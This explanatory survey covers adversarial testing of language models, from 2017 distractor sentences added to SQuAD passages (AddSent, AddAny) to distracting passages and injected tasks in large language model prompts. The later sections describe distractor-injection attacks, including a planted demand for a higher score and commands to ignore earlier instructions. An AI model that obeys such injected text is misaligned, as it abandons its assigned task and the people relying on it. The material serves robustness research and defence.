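# Adversarial examples against question answering, natural language inference, dialogue and translation models

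## The four tasks and how they are tested with crafted inputs

An adversarial example is an input made or chosen to cause a machine learning model to make a mistake that a competent human reader would not. The idea comes from image recognition, where *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) showed that a barely visible change to a picture could make a neural network misclassify it. From 2017 on, researchers applied the idea to language systems, some of which by then scored close to people on standard tests, to find out whether those systems understood what they read. Four of the tasks they examined are answering questions about a passage, natural language inference, dialogue and machine translation.

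### The tasks and their scores

In the question-answering task, also known as reading comprehension, a system receives a paragraph and a question and must find the answer in the paragraph. The best-known dataset is SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (*SQuAD*, 2016) built it by paying online workers to write 107,785 questions about paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles. Every answer is a span, meaning an unbroken stretch of the paragraph. For example, one paragraph says that precipitation "falls under gravity", and the answer to "What causes precipitation to fall?" is "gravity".

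SQuAD has two scores. Exact match is the share of answers that agree word for word with a reference answer, and F1 gives partial credit for overlap. Suppose the reference answer is "movement of the monsoon trough" and the system answers "monsoon trough". The scoring program drops articles and punctuation and ignores word order, which leaves four words in the reference and two in the system's answer. Both of the system's words occur in the reference, so precision is 2/2 = 1. They cover half of the reference, so recall is 2/4 = 0.5. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 1 × 0.5 / (1 + 0.5), or about 0.67, while exact match is zero. If a question has several reference answers, the best F1 counts, and the score for the dataset is the average over all questions. The two monsoon answers are a real disagreement between people. When Rajpurkar and colleagues compared human answers with one another,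 people scored 86.8 on F1 and only 77.0 on exact match, mostly because of small differences like this one, so systems should not be judged against a perfect score.

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, entails a second sentence, the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither (labeled "neutral"). Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) introduced the Stanford corpus, SNLI, with 570,152 sentence pairs, in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*. Workers saw the caption of a photograph, without the photograph, and wrote one hypothesis for each label. For the caption "Two dogs are running through a field," the instructions gave "There are animals outdoors" as an entailment, "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" as neutral, and "The pets are sitting on a couch" as a contradiction. The contradiction label depends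 on a convention that both sentences describe the same scene; otherwise the pets on the couch could be other pets.

NLI models are scored by accuracy. The three labels are equally common, so a random guess is right about a third of the time. People sometimes disagree about the correct label. Bowman and colleagues had four more workers label each of about 57,000 pairs. At least three of the five labels matched for 98% of these pairs, but all five matched for only 58%.

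SNLI contains only descriptions of visible scenes, so Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) Multi-Genre corpus, MNLI, draws its 433,000 pairs from ten genres, including telephone calls, government reports and fiction. They present it in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*. The training set covers five of the genres. The test set has a "matched" half from those five and a "mismatched" half from the other five. ESIM, a strong model at the time, reached 86.7% on SNLI when trained on SNLI, but 72.3% on the matched half of MNLI when trained on MNLI.

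A task-oriented dialogue system helps a user get something done, such as booking a room. *MultiWOZ* (Budzianowski, Wen and colleagues, 2018) is a collection of 10,438 written conversations in which one person played a tourist and another a clerk. In a typical example, the user wants a four-star hotel in the centre with free wifi, for three people and five nights from Monday. The system has to keep track of these "slots" (area, stars, number of people), consult a database and reply. Joint-goal accuracy measures whether it has all the slots right at once. The inform rate measures whether it offered a suitable hotel, and the success rate measures whether it also supplied everything the user asked for, such as a phone number. For technical-support chats about the Ubuntu operating system, Niu and Bansal (2018), in *Adversarial Over-Sensitivity and Over-Stability Strategies for Dialogue Models*,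 instead used an F1 score that counts only technical verbs and nouns, so the rest of the wording can vary without affecting the score.

A machine translation model should turn the German "Der Hund schläft" into "The dog is sleeping." BLEU scores the output by the short word sequences it shares with a human reference translation. If the reference is "The dog is sleeping," the output "The dog is asleep" loses BLEU points even though it is also correct. COMET is a trained model that uses the source, the output and the reference to predict the quality rating a person would give. In *COMET*, Rei, Stewart and colleagues (2020) compared the scores on pairs of English-to-German translations where human raters had clearly preferred one of the two. Their correlation figures imply that BLEU ranked the preferred translation higher in about 62% of pairs and the best COMET model in about 71%. Both metrics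 are imprecise for a single sentence, and a drop in BLEU after an attack alters the input does not necessarily mean an equal loss of meaning.

### Why a high average score can mislead

Researchers usually test a model by splitting a dataset at random, training the model on one part and testing it on the other. The test items are new to the model but share the regularities of the training items, so the model can rely on shortcuts. A shortcut is a rule that gives the right answer on most benchmark items without the reasoning the task calls for.

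As a toy example, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers moved the shapes to other corners, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned to use position. At least three rules fitted the original data: shape, position, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. All three give the right answer on every picture from that source, so testing on more of them could not have shown which rule the network had learned.

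Language datasets contain similar shortcuts. If a question begins with "when" and the paragraph contains one date, a system can return the date without reading further; Li, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models*, list this among the known biases of reading-comprehension data. The people who write a dataset also leave patterns, called annotation artefacts, that reveal the label. Adding more data of the same kind does little to fix this, since Geirhos and colleagues observe that even very large datasets usually contain many such shortcuts. A second problem, which Belinkov and Glass (2019) point out in *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing*, is that benchmarks taken from ordinary text reflect how often phenomena occur in it. A model that fails on every sentence with some rare construction may lose only a point or two from its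 average score.

What is needed is a test on which the shortcut and the intended rule give different answers.

### Adversaries, validity and closeness

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, put such a test in mathematical form. An example consists of a paragraph p, a question q and a correct answer a. The standard accuracy of a model f on a test set D is

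Acc(f) = (1/|D|) · Σ v((p, q, a), f)

where the sum runs over the examples in D, and v is the F1 between the correct answer a and the model's answer f(p, q). An adversary A is a function. It takes an example, and optionally the model, and returns an altered example (p′, q′, a′). The adversarial accuracy of f is then

Adv(f) = (1/|D|) · Σ v(A(p, q, a, f), f)

Only the input to v has changed. If the adversary tries several alterations of each example and returns the one on which the model does worst, the model gets full credit for an example only if it withstands all of them. A model therefore has a separate adversarial accuracy for each adversary, and figures from different adversaries cannot be compared directly.

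The figure is meaningful only if each altered example meets two conditions. It must be valid, meaning that a human reader would still judge a′ to be the correct answer to q′ given p′. Otherwise a low score shows only that the test is flawed, so careful studies also give their altered inputs to people. The example must also be close to the original. Jia and Liang don't define "close", but in their own experiment the adversary adds a sentence to the end of the paragraph and changes nothing else. Closeness also helps explain errors. When a model answers the original correctly and the altered version wrongly, the small difference between the two is the obvious place to look for the cause.

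### Why text needs its own methods

With images, both conditions are easy to meet. The brightness of a pixel can change by any small amount. An attacker with access to the network can compute the gradient to find how a slight change to each pixel would raise the network's error, then shift all the pixels by amounts too small to see, so the correct label stays the same.

Text is made of separate symbols, so there is nothing halfway between "install" and "uninstall", and a reader notices any substitution. Belinkov and Glass name two resulting difficulties. It is unclear how to measure the distance between two sentences, and an attacker cannot follow a gradient from one word to the next. The model represents each word as a vector, a list of numbers that the attacker can shift, but the shifted vector may not match any word, so the attacker has to settle for the nearest real one. Counting the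 changed words does not solve the distance problem, because two edits of the same size can leave one text with a similar word and another with a contrary one, as Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019) note in *Towards a Robust Deep Neural Network in Texts*. A paraphrase would be the natural counterpart to invisible noise, but most edits to a sentence change its meaning, and programs that paraphrase reliably were hard to build.

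Researchers therefore gave up on invisible changes and made their inputs in four other ways.

- **Rules.** A program applies a fixed edit to every input. Niu and Bansal swapped neighbouring words, so that "I don't want you to go" became "I don't want to you go". Rules are cheap and easy to repeat, but a synonym that fits one sentence can distort another.
- **Search.** A program tries many edits and keeps those that hurt the model most. It cannot try them all: with a vocabulary of 10,000 words there are 10⁴⁰ possible ten-word sequences. Search gets nearest to the worst case, sometimes with gibberish.
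- **Templates.** The researcher writes a sentence frame and a program fills its gaps from word lists. This gives close control over structure and vocabulary, at some cost in naturalness.
- **Human writers.** People compose or edit the inputs by hand. They can cover more varied phenomena and keep an eye on meaning, but they are slow. Belinkov and Glass put the typical size of a hand-made test set in the hundreds, while automatic ones ran from several thousand examples to more than a million.

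Many studies combine these methods, for instance by having people correct a program's output. Researchers often use templates and human writers to build a challenge set, a fixed test set that isolates one suspected weakness. They can then test every model on the same items, whereas a search generates new ones for each model it attacks.

### Oversensitivity and overstability

A model can fail on an altered input in two opposite ways. Oversensitivity means changing the output when the meaning of the input has not changed. "She bought a bike" and "She purchased a bicycle" call for the same reply, but an oversensitive dialogue model gives two that differ in substance. Overstability means keeping the output, or treating two texts as equivalent, when the meaning has changed. "You need to install Ubuntu" and "You need to uninstall Ubuntu" differ by two letters and call for different replies, but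 an overstable model replies to both in the same way. Both pairs come from Niu and Bansal, who call the two kinds of edit "Should-Not-Change" and "Should-Change".

Adversarial tests of language models need edits that change the meaning as well as edits that preserve it. A model that gave the same reply to every input would pass every test for oversensitivity, and only edits that change the meaning would expose it. Invisible noise in images can reveal only oversensitivity, and some writers on text define adversarial examples in a similarly narrow way. Li and colleagues, for example, describe them as typically preserving meaning.

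### Access, transfer and adversarial training

Attacks differ in what the attacker knows about the model. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs and observe outputs. A white-box attack also uses the model's parameters or gradients. When the attacker can see the probability the model gives to each possible answer, Li and colleagues call the attack grey-box, while other authors count it as black-box. Seeing these probabilities gives the attacker far more information per query than seeing only the final answer.

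Some attacks can be prepared without contact with the target, because adversarial examples made against one model can also fool another. This is called transfer. Szegedy and colleagues found it in image models, where a change computed for one network also misled a second network trained on different data. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) likewise defines transfer as carrying over to models with other architectures and training data. An attacker can train a substitute model, use full access to it to craft examples, and send them to the real target. Transfer also gives researchers a clue to why attacks work. Examples that fool only one model may reflect a quirk of that model, but when examples fool many models, the cause is more likely to be something the models share, such as their training data.

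The most common repair is adversarial training, in which a model is trained on adversarial examples so that it resists them. This is simple for oversensitivity, because the altered input keeps its correct output and the pair can be added to the training data. For overstability, the same pairing would train the model to keep giving an output that is no longer correct. Niu and Bansal instead added a penalty that applies unless the old reply is clearly less probable after the altered input than after the original. They also set out three measurements that such a study needs: the ordinary model on altered inputs, the retrained model on altered inputs, and the retrained model on ordinary inputs. The third shows whether making the model more robust has worsened its normal performance. All three can miss a model that has learned to recognise the adversary's patterns, such as where it places additions,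 and errs again when those patterns change. Detecting this requires a test with a different adversary.

### From single-task models to large language models

The systems that researchers attacked in 2017 mostly did one task each. A reading-comprehension model had an architecture designed for the purpose and learned the task from SQuAD alone, so it could use any regularity in SQuAD as a shortcut. From 2018 on, pretrained models such as Google's BERT replaced these systems. Developers first trained them on large amounts of plain text, typically to fill in hidden words, and then on SQuAD, MNLI or another dataset. COMET is built on a model of this type. Large language models (LLMs) came next. These general text models perform tasks from instructions in a prompt, so one model can answer questions, judge inferences, hold a conversation and translate without a training set for any of these tasks.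 The old datasets are still used, and *Lost in Inference* (2024) evaluates LLMs on both SNLI and MNLI, but the results need more careful interpretation. An LLM may never have trained on a dataset's training part, which would give it less chance to pick up that dataset's artefacts. Its pretraining text may also have included the test items, so a correct answer could come from memory.

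## Distracting sentences added to a passage

The sentences Jia and Liang added to the end of SQuAD paragraphs resemble the question but do not contradict the correct answer. One paragraph is about Super Bowl quarterbacks, and the question asks for the name of the quarterback who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, which the paragraph gives as John Elway. After Jia and Liang added "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV", BiDAF, one of the better models of 2017, changed its answer from Elway to Jeff Dean.

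Placing the added sentence at the end of the passage was partly arbitrary. A sentence at the start would appear where readers expect the topic sentence, and one in the middle could separate a pronoun from the noun it refers to.

### AddSent and AddOneSent

AddSent, their main adversary, derives the added sentence from the question. For "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" it works as follows.

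1. **Alter the question.** A program replaces nouns and adjectives with antonyms from WordNet, a database of relations between words. It replaces names and numbers with the nearest word of the same part of speech in GloVe, a set of word vectors in which words with similar uses lie close together. "ABC" becomes "NBC" and "domestic" becomes "foreign", which gives "What NBC division handles foreign television distribution?" If the program finds nothing to change, it leaves the example as it was.
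2. **Invent an answer.** The program assigns the correct answer to one of 26 types and looks up the single fake answer that Jia and Liang had chosen for that type. Here the type is a proper noun, and the fake answer is "Central Park".
3. **Turn both into a statement.** About 50 hand-written grammar rules combine the altered question and the fake answer into "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
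4. **Correct the statement.** Five crowdworkers each edit the sentence, since the rules often produce bad grammar. Three others then throw out versions that are still ungrammatical or that contradict the correct answer.

This leaves up to five approved sentences. AddSent tries each one on the model and keeps the one that produces the worst answer. This black-box attack needs only a few queries. AddOneSent, a simpler variant, picks an approved sentence at random without querying the model.

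The alteration in step 1 keeps the example valid because a statement about NBC's foreign distribution doesn't affect which division of ABC handles domestic distribution. A model that takes the statement as an answer has treated two different questions as the same one, so AddSent tests for overstability.

### AddAny and AddCommon

AddAny drops the requirement that the addition be a sentence. It searches for any ten words that mislead the model, starting from ten words drawn at random from the 1,000 most frequent in a standard English corpus. The program then visits the ten positions in random order. At each position it tries 20 random common words and every word of the question, and keeps the candidate that gives the lowest expected score:

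E[F1] = Σ P(â | p + s, q) · F1(a, â)

Here s stands for the ten words added to the paragraph p, q for the question and a for the correct answer. The sum runs over the model's possible answers â, each weighted by the probability the model gives it. The search needs these probabilities because changing one word usually leaves the F1 of the model's top answer the same, so that score can't be used to tell which changes help. With a ten-word question there are about 30 candidates for each position, so one pass over the ten positions takes about 300 queries. The program makes up to six passes and stops as soon as the model's answer has no overlap with the correct one. If the first three passes fail, it adds four more random starting sequences and searches from all of them in parallel.

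The resulting sentences are gibberish made largely of words from the question. Nothing in the procedure prevents them from contradicting the correct answer, but Jia and Liang found no such case among the 100 they checked. To see whether the words from the question were essential, they also ran AddCommon, the same search restricted to common words.

### How far the scores fell

Jia and Liang tested BiDAF and Match-LSTM, another neural model, against all four adversaries on 1,000 random SQuAD examples. They tested each model in a single version and as an ensemble, which combines several trained copies.

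| Adversary | What it adds | What it needs from the model | Average F1 of the four models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | Nothing | about 76 |
| AddOneSent | One approved sentence, at random | Nothing | 43.4 |
| AddSent | The worst of up to five approved sentences | Answers | 31.3 |
| AddCommon | Ten common words | Answer probabilities | 46.1 |
| AddAny | Ten common words or question words | Answer probabilities | 6.7 |

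AddCommon lowered the score by about 30 points using words unrelated to the question, so added text can mislead such a model without resembling the question. The attack is far stronger when the text does resemble the question, as in AddAny, which reduced the score to 6.7.

Jia and Liang had designed their method with these four models in mind, so they also ran AddSent on twelve others that they had not used during development. Across all sixteen, average F1 fell from 75.4 to 36.4. The ranking also changed. The ReasoNet ensemble scored highest on ordinary questions, at 81.1, but fell to 39.4 under attack. The single-model version of Mnemonic Reader fell from 78.5 to 46.6, which was the highest score under attack. Jia and Liang suspected, but did not test, that a component of Mnemonic Reader that relates distant parts of the paragraph to one another helped it gather all the evidence for the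 correct answer.

### The comparison with people

Jia and Liang tested whether the added sentences also misled people by giving each question to three crowdworkers and taking the majority answer. People scored 92.6 F1 on the original paragraphs, 79.5 on AddSent and 89.2 on AddOneSent.

Most of the 13-point drop in human accuracy on AddSent comes from the scoring method, which takes the worst result over as many as five versions of each example. People make occasional mistakes on any question. Suppose they make them on 5% of questions, for reasons unrelated to the added sentence. Over five independent attempts, the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, so their measured accuracy would fall from 95% to about 77% even if the added sentences had no effect on them.

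AddOneSent gives people and models a single attempt each, so it is the fair comparison between them. People lost 3.4 points on it, while the sixteen models lost about 29 on average, ending at an average of 46.6.

The wrong answers support the same interpretation. When AddSent changed a correct answer to a wrong one, the four main models had picked words from the added sentence in 96.6% of cases, compared with 27.3% for people. Jia and Liang also read 100 of the BiDAF ensemble's failures and found one added sentence that arguably did answer the question, because the program had replaced "Muslim" with "Islamic". Seven others had small grammatical errors, such as "The Alaskan Archipelago are made up almost entirely of hamsters."

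### What the models were doing

Two further patterns help to identify the shortcut. The BiDAF ensemble withstood the attack more often when the question shared four consecutive words with the original paragraph, which was true of 41.5% of its successes and 21.0% of its failures. It also did so more often when the question was short, with questions of eight words or fewer making up 32.7% of its successes and 11.8% of its failures.

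Both results are what one would expect from a model that finds the sentence most like the question and returns a phrase of a suitable type from it. If the paragraph repeats the question's wording, the sentence containing the true answer is already a close match, so the added sentence is less likely to be a closer one. AddSent always changes at least one word of the question. In a long question many words stay the same, so the added sentence still matches it well, but in a short one a single substitution can remove most of the resemblance. In one failure, the model needed little beyond this resemblance. It answered "corruption" to the question "How does Kenya curb corruption?" when the added sentence was "Tanzania is curbing corruption".

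Training on SQuAD encourages this shortcut. Wang and Bansal (2018) point out in *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training* that most SQuAD answers are in sentences structured much like the question. Relying on resemblance therefore rarely leads a model to wrong answers during training.

The transfer results fit a shared cause of this kind. Jia and Liang tested each model on the examples that AddSent had chosen against the other three. Scores ranged from 31.6 to 40.3, not far above what each model scored against its own attack, and lower than on AddOneSent's random choices. A sentence that misleads one model is therefore more likely than average to mislead another. AddAny's word sequences transferred less well. The BiDAF ensemble scored 2.7 on sequences found by searching against it, but 60.9 on those found against the single Match-LSTM. Models averaged about 51 on sequences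 found against another model, compared with 6.7 on their own. Much of AddAny's effect apparently came from peculiarities of the attacked model.

### A repair that failed, and why

Jia and Liang tried adversarial training as a remedy. Correcting a sentence by hand for every training example would have cost too much, so they ran only the first three steps of AddSent on the SQuAD training set. They then trained BiDAF from scratch on the original data plus the uncorrected results. This model's F1 on AddSent was 70.4, compared with 34.8 for a BiDAF model trained on the original data alone, and it lost less than a point on ordinary questions.

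Jia and Liang then changed two details of the attack. AddSentMod puts the added sentence at the start of the paragraph and uses a new list of fake answers, replacing a person's name with "Charles Babbage" where AddSent used "Jeff Dean". People would hardly notice a difference in difficulty. The ordinary BiDAF scored 34.3 on AddSentMod and the retrained one 39.2, so almost all of the gain from retraining disappeared. They concluded that the retrained model had learned to ignore the last sentence and reject the usual fake answers.

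In AddSent's training data, the last sentence never contains the correct answer, and a phrase such as "Jeff Dean" is always wrong. Wang and Bansal's version, AddSentDiverse, removes both clues. It inserts the distractor at a random place in the paragraph and uses as the fake answer a random answer of the same type from the whole SQuAD training set, so a name that is wrong in one example is correct in another.

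They trained a stronger extension of the 2017 BiDAF model, which ranked third among single models on the SQuAD leaderboard in January 2018. Adversarial examples made up 20% of the training data. The table gives F1 for each combination of training and test data.

| Training data | Ordinary SQuAD | AddSent | Sentence moved to the front | Sentence at a random place | AddSentMod |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
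| SQuAD only | 84.7 | 42.5 | 41.5 | 40.5 | 42.0 |
| With AddSent | 83.8 | 79.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 46.9 |
| With AddSentDiverse | 83.5 | 77.0 | 77.5 | 76.0 | 77.1 |

The middle row shows the same failure as in 2017 and separates its two causes. Moving the added sentence to the front lowered the AddSent-trained model's score by about 28 points, and also changing the fake answers lowered it by another 5. The model had therefore relied mainly on the sentence's position. A separate experiment confirmed this with a model trained with the sentence always at the front, which scored 79.8 when the test sentence was also at the front and 60.2 when it was at the end.

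With AddSentDiverse, the adversarial scores are nearly equal, but they remain 6 or 7 points below the score on ordinary questions, which itself fell by about a point. Wang and Bansal thought the model lacked information about opposites, because word vectors come from the contexts in which words appear, and "domestic" and "foreign" appear in similar contexts. So they marked each word of the question and paragraph according to whether the other text contained a synonym or antonym of it listed in WordNet. After adversarial training, the model with these marks scored 78.9 on AddSent and 84.5 on ordinary questions. Without adversarial training, the marks raised its AddSent score only from 42.5 to 44.6. Ordinary SQuAD seems to contain too few cases in which an antonym matters for a model to learn how to use the marks.

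In a third of its remaining errors on AddSent, the final model answered with a phrase from the added sentence, mostly where the attack had replaced a name. Most of the other errors were on questions that it also got wrong without an added sentence. The improvement is real, but all of the test sets used AddSent's rules for altering a question, and they differed in position and fake answers, the two things that AddSentDiverse had varied in training. Wang and Bansal did not establish how the model would handle a distractor of another design.

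*Power in Numbers* (2024) repeated the experiment with a newer model and distractors written by GPT-3.5, and varied the number of distractors. Training with one distractor again protected the model mainly against one distractor in the same place, while training with four or five generalized better to other numbers and positions.

### Questions without an answer

*Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) examines the task itself as a possible source of the problem. In the original SQuAD, every question has an answer in the paragraph, so a model can choose the phrase that seems most related to the question without checking whether the text supports it. SQuAD 2.0 adds 53,775 questions that their paragraphs do not answer, and the system has to recognise these and abstain.

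Crowdworkers wrote these unanswerable questions, in an early case of people writing examples to defeat a model. Each question had to be on the paragraph's topic, and the paragraph had to contain a plausible wrong answer. One paragraph mentions the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940 and a 1937 treaty on whale hunting, which it doesn't name. The worker asked for the treaty's name, so that the Act would look like the answer. In a sample of 100 such questions, 7 were in fact answerable.

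The best system the researchers tried scored 85.8 F1 on the original SQuAD and 66.3 on SQuAD 2.0, after training on each. People scored 91.2 and 89.5. A program that always abstained would have scored 48.9 on SQuAD 2.0, so the system's score was closer to that than to the human score. About half of the system's wrong answers to unanswerable questions exactly matched the plausible answers the workers had planted.

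Rajpurkar and his co-authors also generated unanswerable questions automatically, using the word replacements from AddSent. After training on such questions, the same system scored 89.6 on a mixture of these and ordinary questions, compared with 67.6 on the corresponding part of SQuAD 2.0. Models evidently learn questions generated by a small set of rules much more easily than the more varied questions people write. This is also a reason for caution about the high scores that follow training on AddSent.

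Tran, Do and colleagues (2023), in *The Impacts of Unanswerable Questions on the Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension*, tested whether training on unanswerable questions helps models resist added sentences, as might be expected because both require attention to small differences in wording. They used three pretrained models and an attack similar to AddOneSent. Under attack, RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, fell from 91.5 to 70.5 F1 when trained on the original SQuAD. When trained on SQuAD 2.0, which includes unanswerable questions, it fell from 84.8 to 58.0, which looks worse.

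The reason was that the model could now fail by switching from the correct answer to "unanswerable", which it did in about 20% of the questions. In many of these cases the correct answer was still its second choice. When Tran and colleagues removed the option to abstain, the SQuAD 2.0 version scored 75.1 under attack, nearly 5 points higher than the other version, and the two other models gained 6 and 7 points. This gain requires knowing in advance that the question has an answer.

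Tran and colleagues next attacked RoBERTa trained on SQuAD 2.0 by adding a sentence that repeated the question with "not" in front of an adjective. For a question about which choice "is typically left independent", they added that the "base64 choice is typically left not independent", which a human reader can easily dismiss. RoBERTa's score dropped from 78.1 to 21.0, most often because it labeled the question unanswerable. Tran and colleagues infer that the model still finds the one sentence most like the question, as models did in 2017, but now uses only that sentence to decide whether an answer exists.

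### Later models on AddSent

Pretraining raised scores on AddSent more than most of the specific defences did. *Toward Adversarial Training on Contextualized Language Representation* (2023) gives scores for the smaller version of BERT and the larger version of DeBERTa, a later model of the same family. BERT scored 65.7 F1 on AddSent and 74.3 on AddOneSent, while DeBERTa scored 86.5 and 89.1. The human scores from 2017 were 79.5 and 89.2, so DeBERTa nearly matched people on AddOneSent, the fair comparison. Adversarial training that disturbs the model's internal representation of the text added only about a point to each of DeBERTa's scores.

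Small models still have this weakness. In *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness*, Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh (2026) tested two sizes of ELECTRA, another pretrained model. The version with 14 million parameters found the exact answer to 78.2% of ordinary questions and 54.0% of AddSent questions. The version with 110 million parameters scored 85.5% and 68.9%. When AddSent examples made up a fifth of the training data, the larger model rose to 88.4% on AddSent, and a method aimed at confusions between names brought it to 89.9%. The smaller model rose to 66.6% on AddSent but fell to 62.9% on ordinary questions. Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh report no test with the sentence moved to the front and new fake answers. A model trained on AddSent did poorly on that test in 2017, so it is hard to tell how much of the larger model's improvement is general and how much comes from learning to recognise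 AddSent's sentences.

No published AddSent scores appear to exist for the leading LLMs of 2025 and 2026. Researchers still use the old examples as fixed test sets. For example, *Look Within or Look Beyond?* (2025) uses AddSent and AddAny to compare ways of fine-tuning models. A fixed AddAny set is a much weaker test than the original, because its word sequences were found by searching against 2017 models and transferred poorly even among those.

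### Distractors in the prompts of large language models

LLM prompts often contain text that nobody selected with care, such as search results, earlier conversation or program output. Researchers have therefore moved from adding single misleading sentences to adding whole distracting passages. *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning*, an early example from 2024, used questions that require facts from several paragraphs. GPT-4's F1 score fell by 14 points when the prompt contained four additional paragraphs that seemed to lead to another answer.

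In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to eleven existing tests, which cover reasoning, alignment, tool use and questions about supplied documents. Each of the 2,766 problems appears in four versions: alone, with a random document, with a random chat history, and with a "hard negative", a passage that an LLM wrote to resemble the problem without helping to solve it. They tested seven reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer.

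Hard negatives generally did the most damage. On MultihopRAG, a set of questions that draw on several documents, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 84.0% correctly without a distractor, 81.0% with a random document and 33.0% with a hard negative. On AIME, a mathematics competition whose problems contain everything needed to solve them, its accuracy fell only from 87.7% to 83.2%. DeepSeek-R1 showed the opposite pattern, falling from 70.0% to 63.3% on MultihopRAG and from 76.0% to 41.4% on AIME. Distractors can therefore sharply reduce accuracy even when a model does not have to look for facts in the prompt.

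Two of the study's claims need qualification. The reported performance drop of up to 80% comes from the smallest DeepSeek model tested and compares harmonic means, which a single very low score pulls down sharply. On one tool-use test, the model went from 10.2% to 0.8%. Its ordinary average over the eleven tests falls from 48.5 to 26.8, a loss of 45%, which is still large. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on BBQ, a test for social bias in answers, fell from 94.0% to 60.5% with hard negatives, but only to 90.0% with a random document. Lee and colleagues cite the larger fall as evidence that even random text can make a model misaligned.

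When Lee and colleagues sorted the examples by how similar the distractor was to the question, the models reasoned at greater length and were less accurate on the more similar ones. The length of the distractor did not have this effect, so a longer prompt does not explain the extra reasoning. The models seem to have been working through material that looked relevant.

The researchers then tried to reduce the weakness by training on new examples that contained the same three kinds of distractor, taken from other sources. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, initially had an average score of 24.6 with hard negatives. A prompt telling the model to find the relevant material first raised the score to 25.0. Fine-tuning on model answers lowered the score to 16.7, apparently because the model lost abilities it had before. Reinforcement learning, in which the model tries answers and is rewarded for correct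 ones, raised the score to 31.5.

The best result, 33.4, came from adding a second reward for copying or paraphrasing the helpful part of the prompt while reasoning. If only the final answer is rewarded, a model that guesses or remembers it also receives the reward, just as SQuAD's training data rewarded models for picking the most similar sentence. Rewarding the choice of evidence weakens the incentive for such shortcuts. The benefit depended on the model. The same method raised the score of the much larger Qwen3-30B-A3B from 41.6 to 44.4.

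### Distractors that set a task of their own

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Distractor Injection Attacks on Large Reasoning Models*, added a second task to the prompt, along with an instruction meant to draw the model away from its main task. The second task could be a competition mathematics problem, a programming exercise, a logic puzzle, a string of brackets to complete or an arithmetic problem such as 47 × 12 + 39. In one example, the model has to judge which of two responses is better, and one response contains a mathematics problem and a demand for a higher score if the model solves it.

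Of the six models tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the most robust. On MMLU-Redux, a set of multiple-choice questions on general knowledge, its accuracy fell from 99.0% to between 84.9% and 89.9%, depending on the kind of distracting task. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 89.2% to less than 1% with every kind of task. Qwen-3-8B fell from 84.0% to below 13%, and did worse than the smaller Qwen-3-4B. The difficulty of the task made little difference, as simple arithmetic could lower accuracy as much as competition problems.

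Zhang, Xu and colleagues attribute the effect to the reasoning that the extra task triggers. Their control experiment casts some doubt on this for MMLU-Redux. Plain commands without a problem to solve, such as an order to ignore all earlier instructions, also lowered DeepSeek-R1's score to below 1% and Qwen-3-8B's to 1.6%, so the command alone may have been enough on that benchmark. On a test of tool use, the added problem did matter. DeepSeek-R1 scored 46.2% with plain commands, close to its normal 49.8%, but only 9.2% with a programming exercise in the prompt.

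Training helped considerably. The researchers fine-tuned four open models on about 5,100 good responses to prompts with an inserted task, and then on 1,500 pairs of a good and a distracted response to teach them to prefer the good one. Qwen-3-8B's average on MMLU-Redux under attack rose from about 4.5% to 55.8% after the first stage and 57.8% after the second. Training on the pairs alone raised it only to 4.9%. The best result, 57.8%, is still far below the model's 84.0% without distractions before training.

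These distractors differ from AddSent's in more than length. AddSent inserts a statement about something else, and anyone who understands it can see that it doesn't change the answer, as Jia and Liang confirmed with human readers. An inserted task reads as an instruction, so whether the model should follow it depends on a rule about whose instructions take priority. Here, the developer's instructions, which state the main task, outrank anything in the user's message. A person who received the same message without knowing this rule might well do the sum. The hard negatives in *Lost in the Noise* are closer to AddSent's sentences because they resemble the question and contain no instructions. But Lee and colleagues describe their filter as a check that the distractors do not help answer the question, whereas Jia and Liang's workers removed sentences that contradicted the correct answer. A passage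 could therefore pass Lee and colleagues' filter and still contradict the correct answer.

### Resemblance, length and nonsense

Logic problems offer a cleaner way to study resemblance, because researchers can add rules that look useful but are certain not to affect the conclusion. *QMFOL* (2026) added 20 such rules to each problem. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 lost little accuracy, but several other models lost more. When the researchers gave Qwen3-32B, the least robust model, 600 tokens (words or pieces of words) of unimportant filler instead of the rules, its accuracy hardly changed, so the harm came from the content of the rules.

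In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026), most open-weight models reliably solved four-step deductive problems with 32 irrelevant rules in the prompt. Two of them, phi-4-reasoning-plus and Qwen3.5-9B, still made no errors with 128 irrelevant rules. The 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 fell to 65% accuracy with 64. Neither size nor training for reasoning predicted which models would stay accurate.

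Meaningless text, similar to AddCommon's word lists, has a subtler effect. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put 10,000 tokens of invented words before questions from four benchmarks. They made ten such texts and, unlike Jia and Liang, did not search for ones that hurt performance. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.5's average accuracy changed by at most 0.9 percentage points on any benchmark, and GPT-5.4's by at most 2.1.

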